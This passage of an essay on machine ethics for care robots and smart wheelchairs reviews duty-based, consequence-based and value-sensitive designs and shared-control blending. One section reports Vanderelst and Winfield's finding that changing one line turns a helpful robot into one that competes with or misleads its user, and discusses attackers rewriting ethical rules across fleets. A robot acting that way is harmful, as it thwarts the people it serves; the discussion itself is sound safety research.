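The method only partly solves the problem of choices that nobody listed. The principle covers new combinations of scores, but people still list the actions and duties, and the learning happens while they design the software. Since the finished robot works from a table of numbers, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues might not count it as an explicit ethical agent. The Andersons also imagine a more capable robot, ETHEL, which looks after a room of residents. When one of them asks for a book he can't reach, ETHEL gives this new task a set of scores and compares it with its other tasks. Most of the ethical judgement is in that scoring. The Andersons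 say that a robot could compute the scores from data, sense them or ask the user. That is reasonable for medication, where a doctor supplies the figures, but nobody can supply figures for every kerb that a wheelchair will meet.

### Learning from ethicists

Anderson and Anderson test their principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. They give the machine and an ethicist the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. They report that principles from GenEth, their program for deriving principles in dialogue with ethicists, have been tested this way. The test measures agreement with ethicists, so it is only as reliable as their judgment.

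Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, think intuition is a poor foundation for machine ethics. Experiments have found that morally irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions, and Hooker and Kim doubt that professional ethicists do much better. Their evidence about professionals is indirect because, as they acknowledge, it concerns whether ethicists live by their beliefs, not whether their intuitions are sound. They are more persuasive about disagreement. The Andersons refuse to let a machine act alone in cases of disagreement, but that does not help if the machine is already in a situation where doing nothing is also a choice.

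Hooker and Kim's other complaint is about autonomy. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, which benefits ten thousand shareholders. If each shareholder's gain counts as 1, they argue, the Andersons would have to score the wrong to the manager at −10,001 to rule this out, but at only −2 if there were a single shareholder. This criticism is unfair to the 2006 rules, which use thresholds instead of adding up scores, so that no amount of benefit can justify more than a fixed loss of autonomy. It is a fairer criticism of the reminder robot, whose clauses on harm and benefit set no such limit.

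Their own proposal uses no scores. They treat an action as a plan with conditions attached, and say that interference violates a person's autonomy only if it conflicts with that person's plan. Suppose a man plans to cross the road once no cars are coming. Pulling him back when the road is clear violates his autonomy, but pulling him back from a car he has not noticed does not, because he never planned to walk in front of one.

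This distinction is useful for wheelchairs. A chair that stops at a drop-off its user has not seen helps her do what she meant to do, but the same stop overrides her if she has seen the drop-off and wants to go down it. The joystick signal is the same in both cases, so the chair would need another way to determine whether she has seen the drop-off, such as a warning that gives her time to push the joystick again.

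### Winfield's simulations

Alan Winfield's robots use a program he calls a consequence engine to simulate the outcome of each possible action and choose among the results, instead of following a list of duties. In Robohub, he reports asking the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper whether such a robot was ethical at all. She replied that it was, in a limited sense, because any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences. Winfield himself calls the robot an "ethical zombie" because its rules are hard-coded.

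In trials that Winfield published in 2014 with Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, small wheeled robots stood in for people, and a marked patch of floor represented a hole. When one stand-in moved toward the hole, the ethical robot left its own route to intercept it. When two moved toward the hole at once, the ethical robot sometimes saved one and occasionally both, but in 14 of 33 runs it saved neither. It recalculated so often that it kept switching between them until it was too late to reach either. A robot that went to the nearer one and stuck with that choice would probably have done better. A wheelchair with the same fault might keep switching between two ways round an obstacle until it hit it.

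Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, describe a later version. They put two Nao robots, each 60 centimetres tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with two buttons on the floor. A red robot played a person who had to step on the correct button but did not know which it was. A blue robot knew which button was correct, and its program went through three steps about once a second.

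First it listed five options: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. Next it predicted where both robots would end up under each option. It took the person's goal to be whichever button lay closest to her direction of travel, and assumed that she would go to any button the blue robot pointed at. Finally, it gave each outcome a score between 0 and 1:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

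Here d is the distance in metres between the person's final position and the wrong button. A person standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one a metre away scores almost 1. If the scores of the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2, the robot carried out the best one.

The program worked as intended. When the stand-in for the person set off towards the wrong button, the blue robot waved its arms and pointed to the right one, and the stand-in changed course. When the stand-in was already going the right way, the blue robot left it alone. Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs for each situation. They wrote the program on the assumption that the person would obey, and the stand-in always did, but a real person may ignore a waving robot or misunderstand it.

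Speed is another problem for assistive devices, since a wheelchair can travel more than a metre in the one second between decisions. Faster computers can shorten that interval, but every outcome in the simulation would still depend on guesses about things like whether a pedestrian will step left or right.

### A helpful robot with one line changed

Vanderelst and Winfield then changed a single line of the program. The ethical robot had used the score for the person's outcome. When they replaced this with the score for the robot's own outcome, the robot became competitive, going to the correct button itself and blocking the person if she was heading there too. When they instead put a minus sign in front of the person's score, the robot became aggressive. It directed her to the wrong button if she was on her way to the correct one, and didn't intervene if she was already making a mistake.

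They call this result "hardly surprising". To help someone get what she wants, a robot must be able to predict what she wants and what she will do, and the same predictions are useful for thwarting her. They see three ways this could happen outside a laboratory. A manufacturer might build in behaviour that exploits vulnerable customers. A user or a technician might choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Most seriously, an attacker might change the rules in a whole fleet of machines at once.

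They call explicitly ethical robots "uniquely vulnerable" to such attacks. That is probably too strong, since safety filters are vulnerable too, but damage to an ethical program may be harder to notice. A wheelchair with a corrupted safety filter runs into things, whereas one with a corrupted model of its user's wishes could make it slightly harder for her to go where she likes while staying within every safety limit.

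Vanderelst and Winfield suggest encrypting the ethical rules, or making the robot check them against a secure server and switch them off if the check fails. They think neither measure would stop a determined attacker. Switching the rules off is also acceptable only if the robot is safe without them, so a wheelchair or feeding arm could not rely on them to protect its user from injury. They conclude that the risks raise "serious doubts" about ethical decision-making in safety-critical robots, whose failure could injure someone.

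Winfield's view had changed markedly since 2015, when he wrote that explicit ethical agents had "huge potential for good". In his paper with Poulsen and colleagues, he writes that if such agents ever became practical, he would want a public consultation first, and then stricter oversight than ordinary robots receive. He still values the research as a way to learn what moral behaviour requires.

### Robots that a care home can tune

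Vanderelst and Winfield would guard against bad settings by giving users and technicians no access to a robot's ethics. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, want adjustable settings because people in different places expect different behaviour from the same robot. Writing a separate rule book for each place would take a lot of work. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that a self-driving car would need nearly 200 rules to suit one region.

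They return to the medication problem, this time in a computer simulation. A resident puts off a reminder, then acknowledges it but does not take the medicine. The robot can report this to a care worker, only record it, or remind her again. Its two built-in rules are to obey the resident and to report anyone who acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. It can break a rule only if the action suits the robot's "character" and has support in a database of similar cases that an experienced elder-care practitioner has judged. The character consists of three settings, for the resident's autonomy, her wellbeing and the robot's willingness to take risks.

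Recording the incident without reporting it breaks the second rule but scores 0.5 for autonomy. If the practitioner approved of this for the sake of autonomy, the score must be at least (10 − C)/10, where C is the robot's autonomy setting. When C is 5, the minimum is 0.5, so the robot may record the incident without reporting it, provided that the checks on wellbeing and risk also allow it. Lowering C to 4 raises the minimum to 0.6, which rules this option out.

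Ramanayake and Nallur tried four characters in six situations. When the medicine was a painkiller and the resident had missed no earlier doses, the characters behaved differently. A robot with high settings for autonomy and risk reminded her twice more and then recorded the incident. One with high settings for wellbeing and risk eventually called the care worker. One that favoured autonomy but avoided risk went on reminding her, because its settings ruled out recording. Ramanayake and Nallur concede that this is not ideal, and constant reminders fit poorly with respect for her autonomy. When the medicine was insulin, all four called the care worker as soon as she failed to take it.

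Two ethicists rated the results from 1 to 5, and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. This is weaker support than it appears, because the ethicists had to take each robot's character into account and so were partly judging whether it behaved consistently with that character. In one situation, two robots with different characters behaved identically, and one ethicist gave the first a 3 and the second a 2. Ramanayake and Nallur do not intend the program for real use in its present form, and they point out that it cannot produce some reasonable combinations of behaviour with any settings.

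Tuning is still sensible because a care home can inspect three numbers more easily than a neural network, and if the robot behaves badly, staff can find the cases in the database that led to it. But in Ramanayake and Nallur's examples, the institution chooses the robot's character. Two residents of the same home may want different things from a robot, and a home worried about liability has a reason to set autonomy low.

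### Since 2025

Devices in people's homes now do some of what these prototypes did, in a simpler form. ElliQ, a companion robot that looks like a desk lamp, keeps track of its user's medicines and can notify a caregiver if the user is unwell, according to *Building a Companion* (Berlinger, 2026). It cannot manage the user's financial data, even if asked. A program can do all of this with a timetable, a list of contacts and a few prohibitions, without weighing any duties.

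Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) built a web tool for robot designers called the HRI Value Compass. They collected the values and concerns that researchers raise about robots in healthcare, education and private homes, and asked two groups of ethics experts to check the list. Research on robots that reason about ethics also continues. In December 2026 Robohub featured a tutorial on formal ethical agents and robots at the University of Manchester. Language models offer a new way to score unforeseen situations.

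Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* predicts that robots that support people with mild cognitive impairment will need some form of ethical guidance. These robots would handle household chores, medication reminders and safety checks, most of which leave a robot minutes or hours to decide.

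## Safety first, then the user's own values

In Ramanayake and Nallur's care home, staff can set a robot to give up some of a resident's wellbeing for more autonomy, or the reverse. Adam Poulsen, who studies care robots at Charles Sturt University in Australia, would exclude safety from such trade-offs. Engineers would first build safety into the device, which would then adapt to its user within those bounds. Poulsen, Burmeister and Tien call this approach Values in Motion Design in *A New Design Approach and Framework for Elderly Care Robots* (2018), because they expect a person's values to change with age and experience. The approach developed from value sensitive design, a method that identifies the values of those affected by a technology and turns them into design requirements.

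Poulsen objects to the older method because designers make all the trade-offs, whereas he thinks some decisions have to wait until the robot is with its user. But he and his colleagues argue that, since nobody has found absolute moral truths, a machine should make ethical decisions only in limited situations its designers have specified beforehand, and these decisions should never replace a safety measure. A device built this way is an implicit ethical agent for safety and an explicit one elsewhere.

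### Poulsen's wheelchair

Poulsen's example is a wheelchair that normally drives itself and stops when its proximity sensors detect a nearby object ahead. If the user becomes impatient, the chair can let her control the steering and speed, overriding the autopilot. Poulsen counts this as an ethical decision by the chair, because it gives the user more independence. But if she is about to hit something or someone, the chair locks her out of the controls and drives itself again, however much she values her independence.

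This ordering fits how wheelchairs work, because the safety stop belongs in the fast layer and the choice of who drives can wait for the slower one. It also limits the damage from mistakes about the user's values. If the chair's software wrongly infers that its user loves speed, the safety stop will still keep the chair from driving her into a wall. This partly addresses Vanderelst and Winfield's worry about tampering.

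The decision seems to have little ethical content. A switch marked "manual" would give the user the same freedom without the chair having to represent independence. Reasoning adds something only if the chair decides when to offer her the controls, and then it may also decide not to. That might suit someone whose abilities change a lot during the day. But the user of an ordinary powered wheelchair already has the controls, and she may not feel more independent if she has them only when the chair allows it.

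The lock-out is also more abrupt than necessary. A wheelchair could keep Poulsen's ordering but slow the user down gradually, since the car-racing drivers felt more in control with small corrections than with a sudden takeover. Poulsen does not specify how close a collision must be to trigger the lock-out or when the user gets the controls back, and both would matter to someone who opens doors by nudging them with her footplate.

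### A risk limit, then a ranking

Poulsen gives his ordering in words only. It cannot mean that the safest action always wins, because the safest thing a wheelchair can do is usually to stay where it is. Any chair that moves accepts some risk, so the ordering needs a limit. As a rule for choosing an action, it would have two steps:

1. Keep only the actions whose risk is no higher than the limit.
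2. Among those, choose the one that does best on the value the user ranks highest. If several tie, compare them on her second value, and so on.

These steps give safety strict priority. The obvious alternative is to score each action with a weighted sum, such as the independence it gives the user minus its risk, and pick the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a user wants to cross a busy hospital foyer, and the chair has five options. The numbers in the table are invented. Risk is the number of times the chair would bump into somebody in a thousand crossings, and independence and ease are scored from 0 to 10.

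| Action | Risk | Independence | Ease | Independence minus risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the foyer is empty | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Chair drives itself | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| User drives, at most 2 km/h | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| User drives, at most 3 km/h | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| User drives, no cap on speed | 12 | 10 | 3 | −2 |

With a limit of 5, the first step removes only the last option. A user who ranks independence first can then drive at up to 3 km/h, while one who ranks ease first gets a chair that drives itself. The design's most attractive feature is that the chairs can behave this differently while engineers have only one safety limit to test.

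For the user who ranks independence first, the weighted sum picks 2 km/h instead. Going 3 km/h would gain her one point of independence but double the risk from 2 to 4, and in the weighted sum the added risk outweighs the gain. Under strict priority, this difference in risk doesn't affect the choice because both risks are under the limit. So a chair that puts safety first can, within its limit, be less cautious than one that weighs safety against everything else.

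Above the limit, the weighted sum can allow more risk than strict priority does. Suppose independence matters three times as much to this user, so the program triples her independence scores before subtracting the risk. The five totals become 0, 5, 16, 17 and 18, and the weighted sum lets her drive with no speed cap, at 12 bumps per thousand crossings. Strict priority still limits her to 3 km/h, however she ranks her values. That seems right for the other people in the foyer, who should not be hit more often because she feels strongly about driving. It is harder to defend if she is the only person who might get hurt, but Poulsen's wheelchair treats the two cases alike.

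The result also depends heavily on the limit. With the same ranking, the same user has to wait for the foyer to empty if the limit is 0. At 1 the chair drives her, at 2 she can drive at 2 km/h, at 4 she can drive at 3 km/h, and at 12 her speed is not capped. Whoever sets the limit therefore makes most of the decision, and her values determine only which of the remaining options is used.

A sharp limit is also sensitive to small errors. If the chair estimated the risk of driving at 3 km/h as 4.9 on Monday and 5.1 on Tuesday, the user would lose a third of her speed for no reason she could see. Small errors can also change which option a weighted sum selects, but only when the scores are nearly equal, so the resulting choice is only slightly worse by that measure. Finally, the rule doesn't select an action if every action is over the limit. A designer would have to add a third instruction,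 such as taking the least risky action, though a wheelchair would seldom need it.

### The attentive framework

For the second step, the device needs to know how its user ranks her values. In *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, Poulsen and Burmeister (2019) propose the attentive framework for this, which divides values into two kinds. Intrinsic values are the goals of care, and designers build them in permanently. Extrinsic values describe how a particular person wants to be treated during care, and the robot adapts to them. When a robot gives someone a bath, for example, hygiene and safety are intrinsic, while independence and quietness are extrinsic.

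The robot keeps a list of each patient's extrinsic values, sorted into five bands from most to least valued, and considers the highest first whenever it chooses an action. Poulsen and Burmeister illustrate this with a robot that brings medicine to a patient who has overslept and is getting out of bed half dressed. Without this information, the robot has to decide whether to knock or walk in. If the patient values privacy most, it knocks. If she values independence most, it also knocks, although it could have called a human carer. If she values social connectedness most and dignity least, it walks in.

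The list makes the robot's behaviour easy to follow, but it is a crude guide to what somebody wants at a given moment. A person who loves visitors may still want them to knock. Poulsen and Burmeister add that if this patient also ranked privacy or dignity highly, the robot would probably either knock or ask another patient or a carer to go in. But a patient who is half dressed could find a visit from another patient much worse than one from the robot.

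The robot updates the list in four ways. It asks the patient or her guardian what she values, listens to what either of them says about her values, confers with other carers, and checks its own interpretation. Poulsen and Burmeister do not specify who prevails if these sources disagree. If a daughter acting as guardian wants her mother to have more company and the mother wants more privacy, the robot has two rankings and no rule for choosing between them. It could easily end up following the family's values instead of the patient's. The robot could also ask too often. A computer scientist who reviewed the framework thought a robot that kept checking could become "insufferable".

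Poulsen and Burmeister want the list to sit inside a form of "computational consciousness". They have in mind LIDA, a program modelled on a theory of human consciousness, which its developers have only partly implemented. They fear that a robot without computational consciousness might take "good care" to mean avoiding harm, and confine patients to bed so that they could not fall. The worry is sensible, but a rule against confining people would be a simpler solution. Another drawback, which Poulsen and Burmeister concede, is that patients probably could not inspect or change how a robot with this kind of consciousness makes its decisions. Patients could do both with a plain list on a screen.

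The framework also gives the user less control than the wheelchair example does. Poulsen and Burmeister would fix a robotic limb's speed at the design stage, for safety, whereas the wheelchair's user is allowed to take over its speed. Fixing a maximum speed is reasonable, but someone who eats slowly would want to slow a feeding arm down.

### The 2017 study

In June and July 2017, Poulsen and Burmeister tested the framework by showing four experts a design for a robot that delivers medicine in a nursing home, along with three scenarios. The experts were a nurse, a robotics academic, a computer ethicist and a computer scientist. Three of the four thought the framework was sensitive to patients' values and likely to provide good individual care, but they did not agree on whether it was acceptable.

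They also objected to the robot's attempts to persuade patients to take their medicine, such as bringing it to the patient's mouth. The ethicist suggested that the robot could block the patient's view of the television instead. Poulsen and Burmeister point out that patients might find this intimidating, and the nurse had ruled out intimidation. They dropped direct persuasion from the scenarios before the next stage. All four experts presumably wanted patients to be well, so people can evidently share a goal and still disagree about what a robot may do to reach it.

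An online survey followed in August and September, and 50 of its 102 respondents finished it. They read two scenarios and imagined themselves as the patient, whose top value changed twice in each. The table shows how many of the 50 approved of the robot's behaviour and how many would trust its decision.

| Scenario | Patient's top value | Approved of the behaviour | Would trust the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
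| 1 | Autonomy | 45 | 40 |
| 1 | Respect | 40 | 30 |
| 1 | Dignity | 20 | 35 |
| 2 | Privacy | 45 | 48 |
| 2 | Independence | 41 | 39 |
| 2 | Social connectedness | 38 | 37 |

Most of these figures are favourable, and 66% of those who finished said they were likely or very likely to use the robot. The exception is dignity. When the robot put dignity first, 25 people felt that it had not treated them as they wished, and only 20 felt that it had. Even so, 35 would have trusted its decision. Perhaps they agreed with the decision about the medicine but found the robot rude. The article omits the text of this scenario for lack of space, so it is hard to tell. The result does suggest that a robot can have correct information about which value somebody ranks first and still fail to act on it in the way that person wants.

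The survey also found that 82% wanted to be able to change how the robot makes its decisions, and only 20% would trust it without understanding those decisions. Poulsen and Burmeister take the 82% as support for the framework, because it lets patients influence the robot through their values. But people who want to change how a robot decides may want settings, which would give them more direct control than a robot that infers their values from their behaviour. Poulsen, Burmeister and Tien (2018), in *Care Robot Transparency Isn't Enough for Trust*, add that the participants wanted to see the robot's reasoning only when they did not know the specifics of the situation. Wheelchair users will often be in that position, because a chair that suddenly slows down may have detected something they cannot see.

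Only 12 of the respondents who finished were aged 50 to 79. Ten of them said they were likely or very likely to use the robot, and four would trust it without understanding it, a higher proportion than among younger respondents. This worries Poulsen and Burmeister, who suspect that some older people may be so desperate for care that they would accept a technology before seeing it.

The robot was hypothetical, so nobody in the study saw it. The scenarios assumed that it already had information about what the patient valued, and getting that information is the hardest part of the job. The study therefore measures what people thought of a description, and gives no evidence about whether a real robot could read their values correctly or make anyone safer. Poulsen later cited it, in his paper with the machine ethicists, as having shown that such a robot is "acceptable, usable, and value sensitive",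 but fifty people's answers about a hypothetical robot cannot show that much.

### Who decides between safety and freedom

Poulsen and Burmeister's examples of intrinsic values include both safety and freedom. In their 2018 design paper, Poulsen and colleagues do not let the robot rank one intrinsic value above another, or place an extrinsic value above an intrinsic one. Safety and freedom conflict whenever a wheelchair user wants to go somewhere slightly dangerous, so under this design a person has to choose between them beforehand.

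The paper's design process fairly clearly leaves the intrinsic values to experts. They first describe a care task as a human carer would do it, then as a robot would. They identify the intrinsic values from regulations, nursing codes and healthcare standards, treat all others as extrinsic, and then design the fixed parts of the robot. Older people and their carers later examine this design at a workshop, where they discuss only extrinsic values. A future wheelchair user could therefore ask for a quieter voice or more chances to drive, but the experts would already have decided how much risk she may take.

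Poulsen and Burmeister defend this by pointing out that the law governs patients' safety, so a human carer may not choose to neglect it. This explains why a device needs some safety limit, but not where to set it. Care doesn't always put safety first either, as the Andersons' hospital rule on fully autonomous refusals shows. The strongest reason for treating wheelchairs differently is that they can injure other people. A designer could therefore set a strict limit for risks to others and, with the user's help, a looser one for risks to the user. The two-step rule would work just as well with these two limits.

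The line between intrinsic and extrinsic values has also moved. Poulsen and Burmeister treat privacy as intrinsic when a robot bathes someone, but the 2018 paper treats it as extrinsic for the same task. That paper also treats comfort and emergency help as extrinsic, though both appear among the 2019 examples of intrinsic values. A patient in the 2017 study could rank dignity last, but *Tackling Loneliness in Diverse Communities*, a set of conference slides (Burmeister, 2022), lists dignity beside safety as a value to build in. Some movement is natural in a method that looks at each care task afresh. But users have a say only over extrinsic values, so they lose some control each time the experts reclassify one as intrinsic.

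Dignity is a particularly hard value to fix in advance, as the bath example in the 2018 paper shows. A designer might program the robot to draw a curtain round the bath to protect the patient's dignity, but she might dislike enclosed spaces, fear that nobody would see her if she started to drown, or want to talk to her partner in the doorway. In the same example, the robot deletes its video of the bath to protect her privacy, but only after a few hours, in case she is hurt and somebody needs the recording for a liability claim, which is another trade-off made on her behalf.

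Burmeister's slides also suggest that experts who choose the fixed values may leave out some that users care about. Engineers and healthcare professionals named health, safety, privacy, social connectedness and dignity as key values. The older LGBT+ people in the same project named safe spaces, advocacy, companionship, independence, respect and openness. Both values that Burmeister would build in are on the professionals' list, while independence is only on the older people's. The project was about companion robots for lonely people, so wheelchair users might answer differently, though they would probably care about independence at least as much.

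### Looking for a working version

Nobody appears to have built Poulsen's wheelchair. He and Burmeister moved on to social robots, and *Cybersecurity, value sensing robots for LGBTIQ+ elderly* (Poulsen, Fosch-Villaronga and Burmeister, 2020) restates the approach for them. The robot would adapt to its user within limits set by law, professional ethics and the duty of care. The evidence comes from interviews with 17 older people, and the main example is hypothetical. In it, a robot used for video calls learns that its user is worried about trust and accepts calls only from people he trusts. This keeps out a blackmailer, though an ordinary list of approved callers would have done the same.

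The interviews did produce useful details for designers, such as one person's wish to be able to turn the robot off when they did not feel like talking. Another paper from this line of work, *Value sensing robots* (2020), found that one of the key values of older LGBTIQ+ people was to receive no special attention in care, which is somewhat at odds with a robot meant to tailor its behaviour to them. *Value sensitive design of social robots* (2025) draws on 33 interviews, identifies 16 values and offers design recommendations, but it does not present a tested device.

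Poulsen's thesis on care robots, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, went further by applying a related, care-centred method to a robot's navigation program. In an evaluation, 20 care receivers, carers and managers made different value judgements about the same robot behaviour. This supports Poulsen's view that one fixed design cannot suit everybody. It also makes his robot harder to build, since one person may find a movement respectful while another finds it cold. According to *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a paper about software that adjusts itself while running, nobody has yet worked out how such software should resolve conflicts among values it learns during use.

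Wheelchairs with simpler programs already come close to following the two steps. On the chair that Loke and colleagues tested, LUCI's speed caps serve as the risk limit, and REACT then chooses a heading that takes the user's own into account. The joystick takes the place of the ranked list, so the user can show the chair where she wants to go but cannot tell it that she would prefer an easy ride today. An important departure from Poulsen's ordering is that a LUCI user who thinks the safety limit is wrong can press the override button and drive on.

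## The case for leaving the last word with the user

The argument for letting a user drive on comes from disability services and long predates smart wheelchairs. *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972), whose title uses the standard term of its day, described how services in Denmark and Sweden let people with intellectual disabilities take risks that American institutions would not have allowed. One Stockholm youth club required people to learn to find their way from home to the city centre alone before they could become full members. It sometimes took members to an unfamiliar district and left them to get home by asking strangers. In an Örebro workshop, a 19-year-old man with Down's syndrome operated a punch press that could have crushed his hand.

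Perske thought that removing every risk stunts people's development and lowers them in the eyes of others, which he called "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". One of his examples was that some local governments demanded an outside fire escape and special wiring when a few people with intellectual disabilities moved into an ordinary two-storey house, but not when a family of the same size did. A wheelchair that will not go down a kerb holds its user to a similar special standard, since nobody stops a pedestrian from jumping off one. This restriction treats the user as someone who cannot be trusted with choices that other adults make every day.

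However, Perske asked only for a "fair and prudent" share of risk, matched to what each person can do. The foreman of a workshop for deaf men told him that workers who can hear notice the sound when a lathe is about to break, so he taught his men to watch for it. Perske's argument supports training people as well as leaving them free, but it does not support giving every user the last word on everything. His evidence was also anecdotal. He gave no injury figures, and he could only conjecture that the workers stayed safe partly because their foremen expected them to.

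The disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, who was born with what she calls "unusual hands and arms", sees the risk that Perske defended as the exercise of autonomy. She adds that disabled people spend their lives on "dignity maintenance", the work of keeping their self-respect among people who may pity or despise them (*What Du Bois and I Know About Dignity of Risk*, 2022). A wheelchair that stops in the middle of a shop for no visible reason probably makes that work harder. She also asks doctors to be humble about their predictions, because statistics describe the past. Her caution applies to a chair's estimate of how well the user drives, but much less to its estimate that the user will hit a wall half a metre away.

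Meadours and Gaventa point out in *Dignity of Risk* that people who want to protect someone with a disability can take away that person's choices and chances to learn. James Meadours, a self-advocate and disability rights leader, writes from experience. *Risk as a Right* (2025) notes that dictionaries usually define risk by what might go wrong, but some definitions also allow for good outcomes. Engineers tend to leave out the good outcomes. A safety filter's formula includes distances and speeds, but no term for what the user misses when the device stops them, such as a visit to a friend.

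### When the user's command should not prevail

The man at the punch press risked his own hand, but a wheelchair can break a stranger's ankle. Users recognise this difference. In *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment*, Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues (2016) report that one care-home resident wanted the chair to go where she chose "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it did not hurt anyone. Danger to bystanders justifies overriding a user who drives fast through a crowded foyer, but not one who is about to scrape her own footplate.

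Impaired judgement is a harder case. The same resident admitted that her judgement "isn't always good". An article summary published by Advocate Health, an American hospital group, recommends helping people with intellectual disabilities to make their own decisions, while keeping guardrails "when needed to prevent serious harms". That exception seems right for someone who cannot understand at the time that she is driving towards a staircase, but it would not justify a chair that prevents every light bump. A diagnosis alone is also not enough to justify overriding a user. All ten residents in Viswanathan and colleagues' study had a cognitive impairment, and several could explain exactly when they did and did not want help.

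Sometimes the user did not intend the command, for instance because a spasm moved the joystick. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes a similar problem in a self-driving car. A driver who has been reading looks up, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. If the car gives him full control as soon as he touches the wheel, he may cause a crash. Cancelling a spasm does not go against the user's will, so even a firm believer in dignity of risk can accept it.

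But a device cannot easily distinguish a user's mistake from a command based on information the device lacks. In another of Trautman's examples, a crowd waiting for a lift blocks a robot's way to a service lift. The person steering the robot hears the lift coming, realises that the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead. A guard that ignores unsafe commands would protect the startled driver, but here it wrongly overrules the user and sends the robot to the edge of the hallway, where it gets caught between the crowd and the lift.

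Requiring a second command could often show whether the user meant the first. The wheelchair would stop at its limit and move on, slowly, only if the user released the joystick and pushed it again. A single spasm would not pass this check, though repeated ones might. The delay would matter little because the chair would already have stopped. The check would not help with impaired judgement, since a person who has misunderstood the danger may well push twice, and it should not let anyone drive into a bystander. But it would leave the final decision to a competent adult who means what she commands and endangers only herself, and none of the objections applies to her.

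### Mixing two commands

In many devices neither the user nor the program has the last word outright, because the motors receive a mixture of their commands. The usual method is linear blending, a weighted average:

u = (1 − α) × user + α × device

In this formula, u is the command sent to the motors, and α is the device's share of control, from 0 (the user drives alone) to 1 (the device drives alone). Some engineers use α for the user's share instead. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) cites eight wheelchair papers that use the formula, and researchers were still using it in 2026.

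*Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) warns that the hard part of using the formula is usually choosing the share. The right share depends on the task, the user's skill and preferences, and the program's uncertainty. Many designers base it on the program's confidence in its guess of the user's goal. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) does this for a robotic arm. Its program compares the user's movement with the movement the program would make towards each object. The closer the match, the higher the probability it assigns to that object being the goal. Its confidence is the difference in probability between the two most likely goals.

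Suppose a cup, a bowl and a phone are on a table, and the program gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of being the object the user wants. The gap between the top two is 0.1. If the designer sets α, the device's share of the command, equal to that gap, the user supplies 90% of the command. A second later she has moved closer to the cup, and the probabilities are 0.85, 0.1 and 0.05. The gap is now 0.75, so the device supplies 75% of the command. The user loses influence as the gap widens, which helps her if the program has picked the right object.

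Even the most probable object on the device's list can be a bad guess. A user who wants to scratch her nose, for example, is not reaching for any object on the list. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) therefore bases the device's share of control on how well the most likely goal explains the user's movements. If that goal explains them badly, the user keeps most of the control.

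*Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) describes two other protections, in a robotic arm that people control through brain signals. The user's share of control never falls below a minimum, which the designers adapt to each person's needs and abilities. That share also rises when the user's command differs widely from the program's, so that the user can break away from the program. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for correcting a robot while it learns a task, also gives the person more control when their commands differ, when the program is uncertain or when the person pushes hard on the controls. It shifts control gradually to give the person time to react.

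These rules treat disagreement as a sign that the person knows better. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) does the opposite where safety is at stake, and may cut the person's share of control to 0.1 if her action is likely to break a stated requirement. Neither approach suits everyone. If pushing hard earns a user more control, a spasm could give it to her when she can't use it safely. Cutting the user's share, however, would have failed the person who heard the lift coming.

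### Left, right and into the post

A more basic defect of averaging is that it can turn two safe choices into a collision. Suppose a wheelchair is heading for a post two metres away. The chair is 60 centimetres wide and the post 20 centimetres thick, so their centres must stay at least 40 centimetres apart. The user steers 20 degrees left and the program 20 degrees right. Either course would miss the post, but most weighted averages of the two would hit it.

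| Device's share (α) | Blended heading | Closest distance between centres | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20° left | 68 cm | Clears the post |
| 0.1 | 16° left | 55 cm | Clears the post |
| 0.25 | 10° left | 35 cm | Hits the post |
| 0.5 | Straight ahead | 0 cm | Hits the post |
| 0.75 | 10° right | 35 cm | Hits the post |
| 0.9 | 16° right | 55 cm | Clears the post |
| 1 | 20° right | 68 cm | Clears the post |

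If neither party changed course, the chair would hit the post at any share between about 0.21 and 0.79. A safety filter placed after the blend would prevent the collision, but it might leave the user stuck in front of the post even though she had chosen a good way round it.

Trautman's 2015 paper proves a general version of this result. When there is more than one reasonable route, linear blending does not give the best combination of safety, efficiency and agreement with the user. A small α gives her hardly any help, a large one overrides a safe choice, and one in between may cause a crash. Greater confidence about her goal does not solve the problem, because she and the program may choose different routes to the same door. Blending fails because the program settles on its own best route before considering hers.

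### Keeping several possibilities open

One alternative is to help the user before the program knows which goal they have. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) describes a program that estimates how much each possible movement would help with each goal, and weights the results by how probable the goals are. Suppose two cups stand side by side at the far end of a table and the user is equally likely to want either. A program that waits until one goal is clearly more probable gives no help. The program in the paper moves the arm forward, because that helps with both cups, and leaves the choice between them until later.

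*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) compared this method with blending in simulations that placed an obstacle between the robot and its target. The result matched the theoretical prediction that linear blending can produce unsafe paths. However, goal-level help gives the user the last word on which cup she gets, but much less say over how the arm reaches it. That may suit someone fetching a drink better than someone driving a wheelchair, who may care whether she goes past the window or past the noisy television.

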